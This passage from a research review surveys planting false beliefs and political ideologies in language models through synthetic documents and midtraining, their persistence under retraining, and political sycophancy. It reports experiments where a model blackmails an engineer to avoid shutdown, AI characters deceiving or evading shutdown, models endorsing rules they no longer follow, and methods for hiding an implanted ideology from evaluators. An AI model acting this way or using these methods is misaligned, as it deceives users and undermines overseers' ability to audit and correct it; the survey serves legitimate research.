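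The last row of the table uses a method that Nutter and colleagues call grafting. They trained the base model, before post-training, on the documents, then added the resulting change in its weights to the finished assistant. This removed most of the damage, but the model also believed the false facts slightly less strongly. When they put the behaviour documents into midtraining and then did the post-training themselves, the model believed in the documents' invented companies and products with almost no drift elsewhere. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from training a finished assistant on synthetic documents, and a builder who controls the earlier stages could avoid it. The midtraining comparison used one behaviour and fairly light post-training, so a full commercial pipeline might give a different result.

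A single false fact can cause drift. Sutradhar and Roger ran the same kind of test on 25 small models, each with one implanted claim. The average probability that the models assigned to "real" for invented things, such as a river called the Ondari, rose from 0.01 to 0.34, while for real things it stayed at about 0.95. They also tried to combine many of these single-claim models into one and found that most of them could not support a consistent account of the world in which their claim was true.

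### Controlling the whole corpus

A developer could avoid the conflict with earlier knowledge by training a model from scratch on text that leaves that knowledge out. Nobody has published a model trained entirely on text that assumes a young Earth, but several groups have trained models only on text from before a certain year. These models learn a worldview that is false in many places from text that people wrote sincerely.

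Asking a modern model to play the part doesn't work well. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that models told to write as someone from 1914 sometimes added disclaimers about what they weren't familiar with "as of 1914". Fine-tuning on period text improved the style, but human readers could still tell the results from real period writing. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that later knowledge is especially likely to get into an answer when it is only causally related to the question, which means the model leaves out the forbidden fact but still uses its consequences.

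Training from scratch takes far more text, and old text is scarce:

| Model | Latest text | Weights | Training text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1905 | 1904 | 3.3 billion | 40 billion |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on version | 4 billion | 80 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |

Economic historians at the universities of Zurich and Cologne built Ranke-4B, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes similar models trained on Polish text from before 1918. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM almost entirely from books in Harvard's library. Its corpus is less than 1% the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mix.

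These models learn what to treat as true from their sources. GPT-1905 has learned Lorentz's theory of the electron but nothing about special relativity, according to its model card, *gpt1905 d34*. The models also learn the values of the period. *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), in the Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor, reports an analysis by Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack that found talkie exclusionary, racist and sexist.

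Later knowledge can get into a model even when its training documents are filtered by date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, used an automatic filter to remove documents with signs of a later date. An earlier version of talkie still named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed his New Deal laws, and the released version has some information about the Second World War and the United Nations. Later facts may have entered through modern introductions to old books or through the software that turns scanned pages into text. Levine and colleagues found that the most accurate modern versions of this software sometimes insert modern facts.

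Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that the library catalogue had filed under the year of their first issue. They then asked each model about 1,744 historical events. Under their strict marking, TypewriterLM gave correct accounts of at most 0.1% of the events after its cut-off, and talkie of none. But TypewriterLM gave correct accounts of only 6.2% of the events before its cut-off, and talkie 34.5%. A model that recalls so few earlier events could have absorbed many later documents without the test detecting them. Luo and colleagues add that the test would also miss leaked social values.

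Modern influence can also enter during post-training. Talkie learned to converse partly from etiquette manuals and cookbooks, but Claude, a modern assistant, graded its answers during later training, and one version ended up writing in the bulleted style of a web article. Luo and colleagues restricted example answers to words from a single old passage plus a short list of function words, which limits leakage but probably also makes the model less useful as an assistant.

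Ignorance also lowers performance, as the oil example suggests. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie on modern web text with the same amount of compute, and it scored higher than talkie on standard tests. Removing questions that a person in 1930 couldn't have answered closed about half of the gap. They suspect that badly scanned text and a different mix of subjects explain much of the rest.

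Even a sealed archive is not a single consistent worldview. *Chronologic* (2026) found talkie only modestly good at imitating a given decade, perhaps because training on a century of text doesn't teach the model which views belong to which year. An archive also contains observations that its theories can't explain. By 1905 astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit doesn't quite follow Newton's laws, and Einstein later explained the difference with general relativity. Levine and colleagues mention a proposal to test whether a model with a 1911 cut-off could discover that theory. Today's historical models are far too weak, but a much stronger one might use the evidence in its corpus to find the errors in its worldview.

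A 1913 archive wouldn't help the religious school either, because by 1907 physicists had used uranium to date rocks at over a billion years old. The school would have to filter out everything in modern text that implies an old Earth, including much of astronomy and the oil industry's manuals, or pay for a synthetic corpus thousands of times larger than SDF's usual 20 million tokens.

### Whether a capable model would see through it

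When Wang and colleagues published their work on SDF, one critic compared the trained models to Soviet party members who learned the claims in *Pravda* and repeated them when required, without necessarily believing them. The critic argued that a model may learn planted claims as a surface response while a deeper part of it tracks which documents sound synthetic, and that a model that reflects on those claims may find that many are lies. The critic also warned that deliberate lying in training could make models distrust their developers.

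One of the researchers behind SDF replied that nobody had trained the assistant to recite anything. The training documents looked like ordinary web pages, yet the belief spread to the assistant's answers and survived a warning about the method. To address distrust, the researcher proposed disclosing the practice, and compared this to a virology lecturer announcing on the first day that the course contains some false details to hinder anyone planning a weapon. The researcher argued that students would still trust the rest. The critic answered that the model would also learn from such an announcement that its developers are willing to corrupt its most trusted source of information.

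A later forum post, *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, extends the worry to documents written to give models good values. Such documents describe things that no other text mentions, so a capable model could recognise them as fabricated and come to resemble a child who discovers that its parents have lied about the world. Commenters replied that there was no evidence of this, and that a model would need to recognise the documents during training or recall them in detail later. They added that developers could just tell the model what the documents were for.

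In experiments so far, plausible false claims have held up better than claims that contradict basic science, which Slocum and colleagues found to be brittle. A comparison with readers of *Pravda* helps explain the difference. A Soviet citizen could check claims about full shops by going shopping, but had no such check on claims about a distant war. A language model that only answers questions mostly has no way to check what it has been taught. An agent that runs code, reads sensor data and sees whether a well produced oil can check, and companies increasingly use models this way. A harder test than asking the model what it believes would be to plant 100 false facts, train it to pick out 50 of them, and see whether it can then pick out the other 50.

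### Values make no predictions

The coherence argument applies only to claims that observations can contradict. "Taxation is theft" predicts nothing about ice layers, oil wells or tax receipts. Two models could give the same answers about how much a tax raises, who pays it and how people respond, but different answers about whether the state may collect it. A builder who changes only a model's values therefore doesn't have to change its factual claims.

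Values can still conflict with one another. For example, the view that all taxation is theft is hard to reconcile with support for publicly funded police. But libertarians, socialists and conservatives have all worked out positions that avoid such conflicts, so we can't use consistency to decide which of them a model should hold.

Most political worldviews also contain factual claims. A libertarian model might say that every minimum wage destroys jobs, which employment data can test. Its builder could drop that claim, keep the moral principle, and teach the model to mention the costs of regulation first. Such an assistant could date rocks, find oil and forecast tax revenue as well as any other, so its performance on those tasks would not reveal its politics to outsiders.

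## Whether implanted values survive further training

Most models are trained further after they are first built. A company that licenses a libertarian assistant may retrain it to handle customer complaints, and the builder will probably want to improve its coding or reasoning. This training has nothing to do with libertarianism, but it changes the weights that produce the libertarian answers.

Experiments on whether implanted values survive further training have had very different results. In one, training on a few thousand ordinary examples erased the advantage of a value training method, while in another a value survived training on two million conversations. Most of this research concerns values that AI companies want their models to have, such as honesty toward their developers, and none of it concerns a political ideology. But someone building an ideological model would use the same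 methods, so the results are a useful guide.

### Why models might spring back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are elastic, meaning that they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Their argument starts from data compression. Software can use a model's predictions to compress a text, storing each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Apart from the units, this is the same as the training loss, so lowering the loss shortens the compressed file.

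A model has limited capacity, so it can't compress all its training data equally well. The shortest total file comes from favouring the largest dataset, where a tiny saving per token counts trillions of times. Ji and colleagues considered a large dataset D₁, such as the pretraining text, and a small one D₂, such as the examples that teach a model its values. If someone then adds a little more training data of another kind, the model's fit to both gets worse, and roughly

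|D₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| · Δ₂

where |D| is the size of a dataset and Δ is the increase in bits per token. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the weaker spring stretches further.

Suppose a builder gives Olmo 3 an ideology with 20 million tokens of documents, about what synthetic document finetuning uses for a single fact. The pretraining text is about 300,000 times larger, at 5.93 trillion tokens. If later training raises the loss on the pretraining text by a millionth of a bit per token, the formula gives an increase of 0.3 bits per token on the ideological documents. Over a 50-token sentence from those documents, that adds up to 15 bits, which would make the sentence about 33,000 times less probable. For Olmo 3's 45.4 billion tokens of example answers, the same formula gives an increase of only about 0.00013 bits per token.

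The formula holds only up to a constant factor and depends on assumptions about how the data is distributed. It also assumes that the model compresses all the training data at once. In practice a model trains on its data in sequence, and recent examples can have influence far out of proportion to their number. A builder therefore can't use the theory to predict whether a value will last longer if it is added during midtraining or at the end of training.

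To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on several datasets, saving a copy after each third of the data. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. The loss was lower in all 27 comparisons when the later copy was trained on the earlier copy's answers. For the first and last copies of Llama 2 7B on one dataset, it was 0.167 in that direction and 0.235 in the other. But some of the other gaps were tiny, and the earlier copies may simply have written more predictable answers.

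In their rebound experiment, they trained two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. The models with the most positive training scored highest at first, but their scores fell fastest and ended up lowest. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

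The added data in that experiment directly opposed the value, but customer complaints usually wouldn't. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, used harmless data instead. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on 3,000 everyday examples and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. The rate was 2.1% before training and 12.7% after training on randomly chosen examples. It was 18.4% after training on the examples with the strongest effect on the weights, and 5.8% after training on those with a moderate effect.

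The examples with the strongest effect were mostly tasks with very short answers, unlike the long answers an assistant normally gives. Training on them also left the model closer to its pretrained version, as elasticity predicts. Retraining an assistant to label complaints with one word might therefore erode its values more than training it to write full replies. However, these results are about refusing harmful requests, and the effect on political stances may differ.

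### Compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested empathy for animals, a value that AI companies mostly neglect, which makes its survival easier to measure. They used a language model to write roughly 3,000 documents, such as institutional reports, that linked being a helpful and honest AI with empathy for other species. The documents presented animal welfare as something competent institutions take into account, without ever telling the reader to care about animals.

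For comparison, the researchers trained a second model on questions about animals with compassionate answers instead of documents. They then gave both models 26 new scenarios, on subjects such as farming and urban planning, and another language model graded the reasoning. The model trained on documents scored 77%, and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40%.

Part of that gap probably comes from the amount of training. The documents contained 5.12 million tokens, about 27 times as many as the 0.19 million in the compassionate answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that they compared two whole training methods and not just two formats.

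They then trained the models on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 5,000 examples, the documents' advantage was gone. This later training was gentler than the original, with a smaller LoRA adapter and a quarter of the learning rate.

The paper is inconsistent about this result. According to its list of contributions, the increase in compassion survives conventional fine-tuning, but according to its abstract, unrelated training erodes it. The abstract is probably more reliable, because it gives a specific number of examples and suggests that developers may need to take explicit steps to preserve such values.

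Brazilek and Tidmarsh ran the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already turned into an assistant, so it also doesn't really test midtraining, despite the paper's title. Their setup is much like that of an outsider who adds an ideology to a finished open model.

### The Charter and the cheapest crew

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in more depth in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, so that the models would know little about it from pretraining. One set of documents described clerks who follow a Charter of seven rules for choosing a crew. For example, a crew must have enough skill for the voyage, and crews with fewer voyages that year go first. None of the rules mentions cost. Another set, called Coin, described clerks who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

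The researchers midtrained base models on one set or the other, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, and gave them basic assistant training. They then taught the models the task with 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In one example, only a crew called Kest was skilled enough for the voyage, and its quote of 405 coins was also the lowest, so a model could learn to choose Kest for either reason. In the test voyages, the Charter's crew was not the cheapest, and on average it cost about 1.5 times as much as the crew that was.

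The largest model was GLM-4.5-Air, with 110 billion weights. It trained on 190 million tokens of Charter or Coin documents, counting four passes over the same text. The table shows how often it chose the Charter's crew:

| Midtraining documents | All task examples ambiguous | 2% of examples favour profit | 2% of examples favour the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
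| Coin | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When the examples were ambiguous, the documents largely determined which motive the model followed. But when 164 of the 8,192 examples showed a clerk preferring profit to the Charter, the Charter model's rate fell from 90% to 13%. Midtraining on a billion tokens of Charter documents raised that only to 17%. After the contrary examples, the Charter model also chose its preferred crew less often as that crew's extra cost rose, though the extra cost had not affected its choices before.

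Elasticity alone can't explain this, because it should have returned the model to about 37%, the rate for the model that never saw the Charter, and this one ended up far below that. It had learned something new from the 164 examples. The model trained on unrelated text also learned from a small number of examples, and its rate rose from 37% to 77% when 2% of them favoured the Charter. So 164 clear examples had most of the effect of 190 million tokens of documents.

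The Coin model was more resistant. With 2% of examples favouring the Charter, it still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time and the Charter's crew 38%. Its preference for profit became much weaker but did not reverse, although Baines and colleagues write that the preference reversed in both directions.

The paper also gives three sizes for the conflicting data: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. The examples were between 300 and 1,200 tokens long, so 164 of them should total between about 49,000 and 197,000 tokens, which makes the lowest figure unlikely. The other two could both be roughly right if 80,000 counts each example once and 180,000 counts both passes through the data. The paper consistently gives the number of examples as 164, so that is the better figure to use. The model trained only on the clerks' replies, about 2% of the text, so the part that changed its behaviour was at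 most a few thousand tokens long.

The game is simple, and the researchers trained most versions only once. But the pattern also appeared in two smaller models from another company. In Gemma 3, the rate fell from 65% to 9% in the 12-billion-parameter model and from 75% to 5% in the 27-billion-parameter model.

### Stated and enacted values

The Charter model that now usually chose the cheapest crew still endorsed the Charter when asked. It could recall the rules about as well as the version without contrary examples, and was about as likely to list them when asked how it would choose a crew. Its answers to questions about other businesses still favored following rules over making money. One question was whether to give an order to a supplier who was owed it under a fairness policy or to a cheaper one. The two models looked nearly identical in conversation, although they made opposite choices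 when doing the job.

Baines and colleagues got a similar result when they replaced the example answers with reinforcement learning. They used a version of Gemma 4 that could reason before answering, and rewarded correct choices on the ambiguous voyages. The Charter model often used the Charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases that had appeared only in midtraining, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Without reasoning, it made Charter choices after reinforcement learning only 8 percentage points more often than a model trained without Charter documents.

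A plausible explanation is that the reward didn't depend on which motive the model acted on, so training strengthened whichever method was the easiest way to find the right crew. Adding up quotes may be easier than applying seven rules in order. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or ignored them.

This matters for politically tuned models, because most studies measure their views with quizzes and direct questions. Suppose a city retrains a libertarian assistant on its past planning decisions. The assistant might still argue against zoning when asked for its opinion, but recommend that the city refuse every application that breaks the zoning code. The builder would have to look at the recommendations to find out whether the assistant's libertarianism had survived.

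### Rules without examples

A builder can't write examples for every situation, so the documents also have to get the model to apply a value in cases that later training doesn't cover. Baines and colleagues tested this by leaving two of the Charter's seven rules out of the task examples, which this time all clearly favoured the Charter. The models followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without Charter documents. On voyages that depended on the other two rules, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For the larger Gemma 3 model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

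Even this modest transfer relied partly on examples within the documents. About half of the documents applied the rules to specific cases, and the rest described them in general terms. When the researchers replaced all the worked cases with general descriptions and went back to ambiguous task examples, the documents had much less effect. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma chose the Charter's crew 37% of the time, compared with 65% after the usual mix and 22% without any Charter documents.

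In another experiment, further training weakened implanted rules that were absent from the new training examples. The researchers wrote documents about an imaginary programming language, Python 4, with odd rules such as writing AND in capitals. After midtraining on these documents, GLM-4.5-Air followed four of the rules in about 75% of tests. They then trained it on roughly 1,000 programming examples that used four other Python 4 rules but not the first four. Its use of the first four fell to about 50%, and in a smaller Gemma model it fell from 48% to 9%.

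None of those examples contradicted the missing rules, but a model trained on many programs that lack a rule may learn to leave it out. Training a libertarian model on hundreds of policy summaries that never mention liberty could likewise make the model mention liberty less often.

### Values that lasted

The best evidence of persistence comes from models trained from scratch. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents in which AI systems were tempted to do things like deceive people or avoid shutdown, but behaved well. Given a choice between a good and a bad action, that model chose the bad one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents.

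Both models then went through the same post-training, which included over two million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the extra documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the other. Post-training had made the first model's behavior slightly worse, but most of the difference between the two remained.

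Tice and colleagues also trained a model on documents about AI systems behaving badly. This raised its rate of bad choices from 45% to 51%, but after post-training it made fewer bad choices than the model with no added documents. The post-training included safety examples, so it reinforced the good values and worked against the bad ones. In all of these tests, the model chose between two described actions, so the results measure the values it states more than the values it acts on.

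Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested behaviour more directly in *Teaching Claude Why*. In one fictional scenario, a model working as an agent can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after the researchers trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about admirable AI systems. Such improvements didn't fade during reinforcement learning. The comparison model, trained without the documents, also improved during that stage, so here too the later training supported the value.

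Kutasov and colleagues found that training on examples of good behaviour worked better when the examples also explained the reasons for it. Training on about 10,000 conversations in which the model avoided misconduct lowered the average misconduct rate on three such tests from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

The evidence from OpenAI is more mixed. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training models the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents. The researchers then trained the models to reason about mathematics, code and similar problems, without any safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the model whose documents had good AI characters still did slightly better than the one whose documents had bad characters. In more realistic conversations,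 the two did about equally well, and usually at least as well as a model trained without the documents. When the models worked as agents, the documents made no clear difference on average.

Surprisingly, even documents about badly behaved AI could help. The researchers suggest that both kinds of document may have made AI misconduct more prominent to the model, so that later training could teach good behaviour more easily. If so, some of the improvement that developers attribute to a particular set of values may come from training on the topic of AI misconduct.

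### When documents shape what comes later

Documents can also affect what a model learns from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, report that two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values if they were trained on different documents beforehand. In one test, fine-tuning taught both models to like cream cheese, but the earlier documents connected that liking with affordability for one model and with America for the other. A builder could therefore use documents to give a model an ideology and then reinforce it with examples that look harmless.

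When Baines and colleagues repeated this test on six models, the results were less consistent. To separate the combined effect from the direct effects of the documents and the fine-tuning, they calculated

T(both) − T(fine-tuning only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T measures how strongly the model shows the value. A positive result means that the documents and fine-tuning reinforce each other. Of 12 results, six were clearly positive, one was borderline, and five were indistinguishable from zero.

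In Qwen2.5-32B, the documents also protected the model against contrary examples, but only when there were few of them. After training on the documents and then fine-tuning on good conduct, the model had a misconduct rate of 6%. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples showed the opposite conduct, the rate rose to 31%, compared with 65% for a model without the documents. When 20% did, the rate with the documents was 67%, about the same as the original model's.

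Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a more general limit. Training on documents reliably taught a model new associations that shaped what it learned from later training. But it was much less reliable at breaking associations the model already had, even when the model appeared to hold the new belief in tests. The Charter was mostly new to the models, so it should have been fairly easy to implant. Convincing a model that taxation is theft would be harder if its pretraining text mostly treats taxation as a normal part of government.

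### What would reconcile the results

The studies differ in so many ways that no single factor explains who kept a value and who lost it.

| Value | Documents | Later training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion for animals | 5 million tokens, added to a finished assistant | 5,000 unrelated examples | No advantage over question-and-answer training |
| The Charter | 190 million tokens, in midtraining | 8,192 task examples, 2% contrary | 13% Charter choices, down from 90% |
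| Good conduct, OpenAI model | 340 million tokens, in midtraining | Reasoning training without safety examples | A small effect close to the documents |
| Good conduct, model built from scratch | 5.5 billion tokens, in pretraining and midtraining | Assistant training with safety examples | 9% bad choices, against 34% without the documents |

The amount of text used to implant values clearly matters. The model that kept its values best was trained on about a thousand times as many tokens of such text as the animal-compassion model, and they made up 1% of all its training text. Reaching 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining text would take about 59 billion tokens. But the amount can't be the whole explanation, since a billion tokens of Charter documents did little to protect the model's values from training on 164 contrary examples.

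Whether later training conflicts with a value explains more of the pattern. The values that lasted were ones later training supported, and adherence to the Charter collapsed when later examples opposed it. But conflict doesn't explain why the value faded in the animal study, where the later examples were unrelated to it. That study used few documents and added them late in training, and both may have contributed. The studies also used different tests, and a value may seem to last longer when the model answers multiple-choice questions than when it has to act.

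Nobody has yet varied stage, dose, demonstrations and conflict in the same experiment. Baines and colleagues came closest by varying dose and conflict together. They found that the mix of later examples mattered much more than the number of documents.

### Who trains the model last

An owner who controls every stage of training can arrange for all of these factors to favour a value. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents only in the last tenth of base training, so the owner wouldn't have to repeat all of pretraining. The documents should include worked cases and reasons, and the owner could then demonstrate the value in post-training and reward it in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour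 well beyond the subjects used in training.

Keeping contrary examples out is harder. The political content in Olmo 3's example answers leans heavily left, so a conservative developer that put its views into midtraining and then used that dataset would unintentionally train against those views. Few of the examples concern any particular issue, so a small number of contrary answers might be enough to change the model's behaviour on it.

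An outsider who tunes a finished model has fewer tools but the large advantage of training it last. A few hundred examples can shift a model's politics, and the shift will last if nobody trains the model again. The outsider could prevent further training by offering the model only as a hosted service that customers can't retrain. If the outsider gives customers the weights instead, training on a few thousand more examples might weaken the ideology, and the outsider might not notice if it only asked the model for its opinions. Mixing some ideological examples into every later training run would probably help preserve the ideology.

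Neutrality that comes from fine-tuning, as in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, has the same weakness. A company that retrains a neutral assistant on its own documents could accidentally undo its neutrality, even if the assistant still describes itself as neutral.

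## How firmly a stance holds within a conversation

A model's stance can change from one user to the next even though its weights stay the same, because the probability of each answer depends on all the text the model is processing. A user's choice to ask about "a living wage" or "government wage controls" is a clue to their politics, and models often shift toward the view that such clues suggest. This tendency to agree with the user is called sycophancy.

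### How training rewards agreement

Pretraining probably accounts for some of this. Text that uses the phrase "government wage controls" often goes on to criticise them, so the phrase makes criticism more likely. Post-training also contributes, because the people who rank answers for preference training tend to favour agreeable ones, according to earlier research summarised in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026).

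Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely, but raters pick the one that agrees with the user 60% of the time. Under the assumptions behind DPO, the agreeing answer then has a hidden reward that is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. For the model that best balances reward against drift from its starting point,

odds after training = odds before × e^(reward difference / β)

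With β = 0.1, the odds of the agreeing answer rise about 58-fold, which takes its probability from 50% to 98%. Real training rarely gets that far, and raters also reward accuracy. But a model can still end up agreeing with users far more consistently than its raters preferred agreeing answers.

Assistants don't agree with everything, though. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed their views over several turns, asked one of six assistants a question, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Every assistant moved toward the user's taste on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. All six condemned Nazism, even when the user sympathised with it. Four gave strong climate sceptics almost the same answer they gave users who accepted the science. Timoneda concludes that developers decide where their assistants may adapt. That is plausible, but training text is very one-sided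 about Nazism, which could keep that answer stable without any such decision.

On abortion, five of the six models usually declined to take a side when asked directly, but some had already taken one earlier in the conversation, which a test of only the final answers would not have shown. Just before the question, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.9 for strongly conservative users and 6.9 for strongly liberal ones, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

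### The same question in each side's vocabulary

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) measured how much the wording of a prompt affects a model's stance. They call a shift toward the political position that the prompt signals "ideological mimicry". Their dataset, POLI-SHIFT, covers ten disputed topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They tested ten models, changing the terms in a question, the premise behind it or the description of the user.

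One pair of questions is about whether the UK should give Ukraine military assistance. Both versions describe the same policy, but the first refers to "the Ukrainian government" and "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the second to "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". If a model agrees with the first version (4 on a five-point scale) and is neutral on the second (3), the effect of the wording is 4 − 3 = 1 point. A model whose stance didn't depend on the wording would score 0.

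Changing the terms shifted the ten models' answers by 0.74 points on average, and every model moved toward the side whose vocabulary was used. The change reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open models and 4.2% for the three closed models. The shift was largest for Gaza, at 1.10 points, and smallest for immigration, at 0.28.

Some of this shift may be reasonable, because loaded terms also contain claims. Anyone who accepts that an invasion was unprovoked has a reason to support its victim. But a user who writes "the Kiev regime" has offered no evidence against sending aid, so a careful assistant could point out the loaded term and give the same answer about the policy.

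Loaded premises had a larger average effect, 1.14 points, but it is harder to interpret. In the free-text version, one question asks how immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and its counterpart asks how immigration depresses wages. A model that answers each question as asked will seem to change sides. In the multiple-choice version, the models rated separate claims from each side, and a model can agree with both without contradicting itself. The 0.74 figure is therefore better evidence of mimicry. The premise effect still matters to users, because two people who each ask a different one of these questions may come away with very different pictures of immigration.

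### What the model knows about the user

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also put short biographies before neutral survey questions. Changing the word "liberal" to "conservative" moved the average answer by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model. Race, gender, age and education had little effect.

A political label and a stated opinion can affect the same model differently. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by having them comment on 450 short news items. Some prompts described the user's political type, and others included a first-person argument without identifying the user. The models that responded most to the label tended to respond least to the argument, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, moved strongly toward the politics it associated with a label but away from users' stated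 opinions. A test that included only stated opinions would have made it look resistant to pressure.

Models may also adapt their answers to users who reveal nothing about themselves. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models 500 survey questions that divide American parties. When the models had no information about the user, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of questions. This share fell to 14–43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

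In a smaller follow-up, Törnberg and Schimmel had the models guess which answer the person asking wanted. When the person revealed nothing about themselves, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time, not far below the 87% for a declared progressive. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models treat the person as an academic researcher, and that the left lean usually found in models is therefore partly sycophancy.

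This may be right, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", which a model could misread as an instruction to answer as a Republican. The models may also have guessed that the person wanted the answer they would have given anyway.

### What a political-compass score describes

Many of the tuning studies relied on the Political Compass, whose scores depend heavily on how researchers give the test. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave it to eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, using 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other details for each condition. Changing the language often moved a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the test's 20-point axes.

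Personas had a much larger effect. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma scored −2.7 on the economic axis without a persona, −7.4 as a Marxist and +6.9 as a supporter of laissez-faire. Persona descriptions several sentences long generally moved the larger models further than short labels did, but length made no difference to models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. Reminding a model that it was taking a political test usually moved it slightly toward the centre.

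A score near the centre is especially easy to misread. Debevc and colleagues reconstructed the quiz's scoring rules and found that random answers average to the exact centre. The smallest Gemma model scored close to it, but its answers leaned in each direction about half the time, so it probably wasn't responding to the content.

A prompt can also make a model look more centrist without changing its lean much. When Debevc and colleagues told the largest Gemma model to be a centrist, the share of economic questions on which it chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" fell from 61% to 21%. But the share of its economic answers that leaned left fell only from 71% to 64%.

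A single compass score therefore describes a model under only one wording. This doesn't undermine every result from the tuning studies, because the 7.4-point gap that Paschalides and colleagues found between progressive-left and centrist models is much too large for a change of language to explain.

### Partisan personas and real messages

Personas also change how models respond to real political messages. Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, told six small open models to act as a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user. The models rated how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine and passages from news articles, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). About half the messages used slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear. These are the estimated average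 scores:

| Message | Typical user | Left-leaning user | Right-leaning user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets without these techniques | 2.92 | 3.36 | 3.43 |
| Tweets with them | 2.10 | 2.41 | 3.43 |
| News without these techniques | 3.18 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| News with them | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.55 |

The models responded critically to manipulative tweets when they had no partisan persona. They stopped doing so with the right-leaning persona but mostly continued with the left-leaning one. A builder who gives an assistant a partisan persona could therefore unintentionally make it less critical of propaganda.

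However, the manipulative tweets may have taken different positions on the war than the other tweets did, and the personas could have been reacting to those positions. The models may also have been imitating a stereotype of how right-wing people behave online.

### Whether a tuned model would hold its position

A libertarian assistant isn't much use to its builder if it adopts each user's politics. Giving the model an ideology doesn't seem to prevent this. Fu and colleagues gave five models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona through the system prompt. The choice of persona explained roughly 11% to 25% of the variation in the models' stances, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far users moved them. The persona changed a model's starting position, but users could move the model about as far whichever persona it had.

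Assistants become more sycophantic when a user keeps arguing with them. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese and found a median sycophancy rate of 50% under direct questioning and 79% when a simulated user argued. Most models that had seemed to hold a position ended up mirroring the user. Some positions are firmer than others. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) found that arguments reversed models' answers on subjects such as punishment, but hardly affected their answers on whether governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public.

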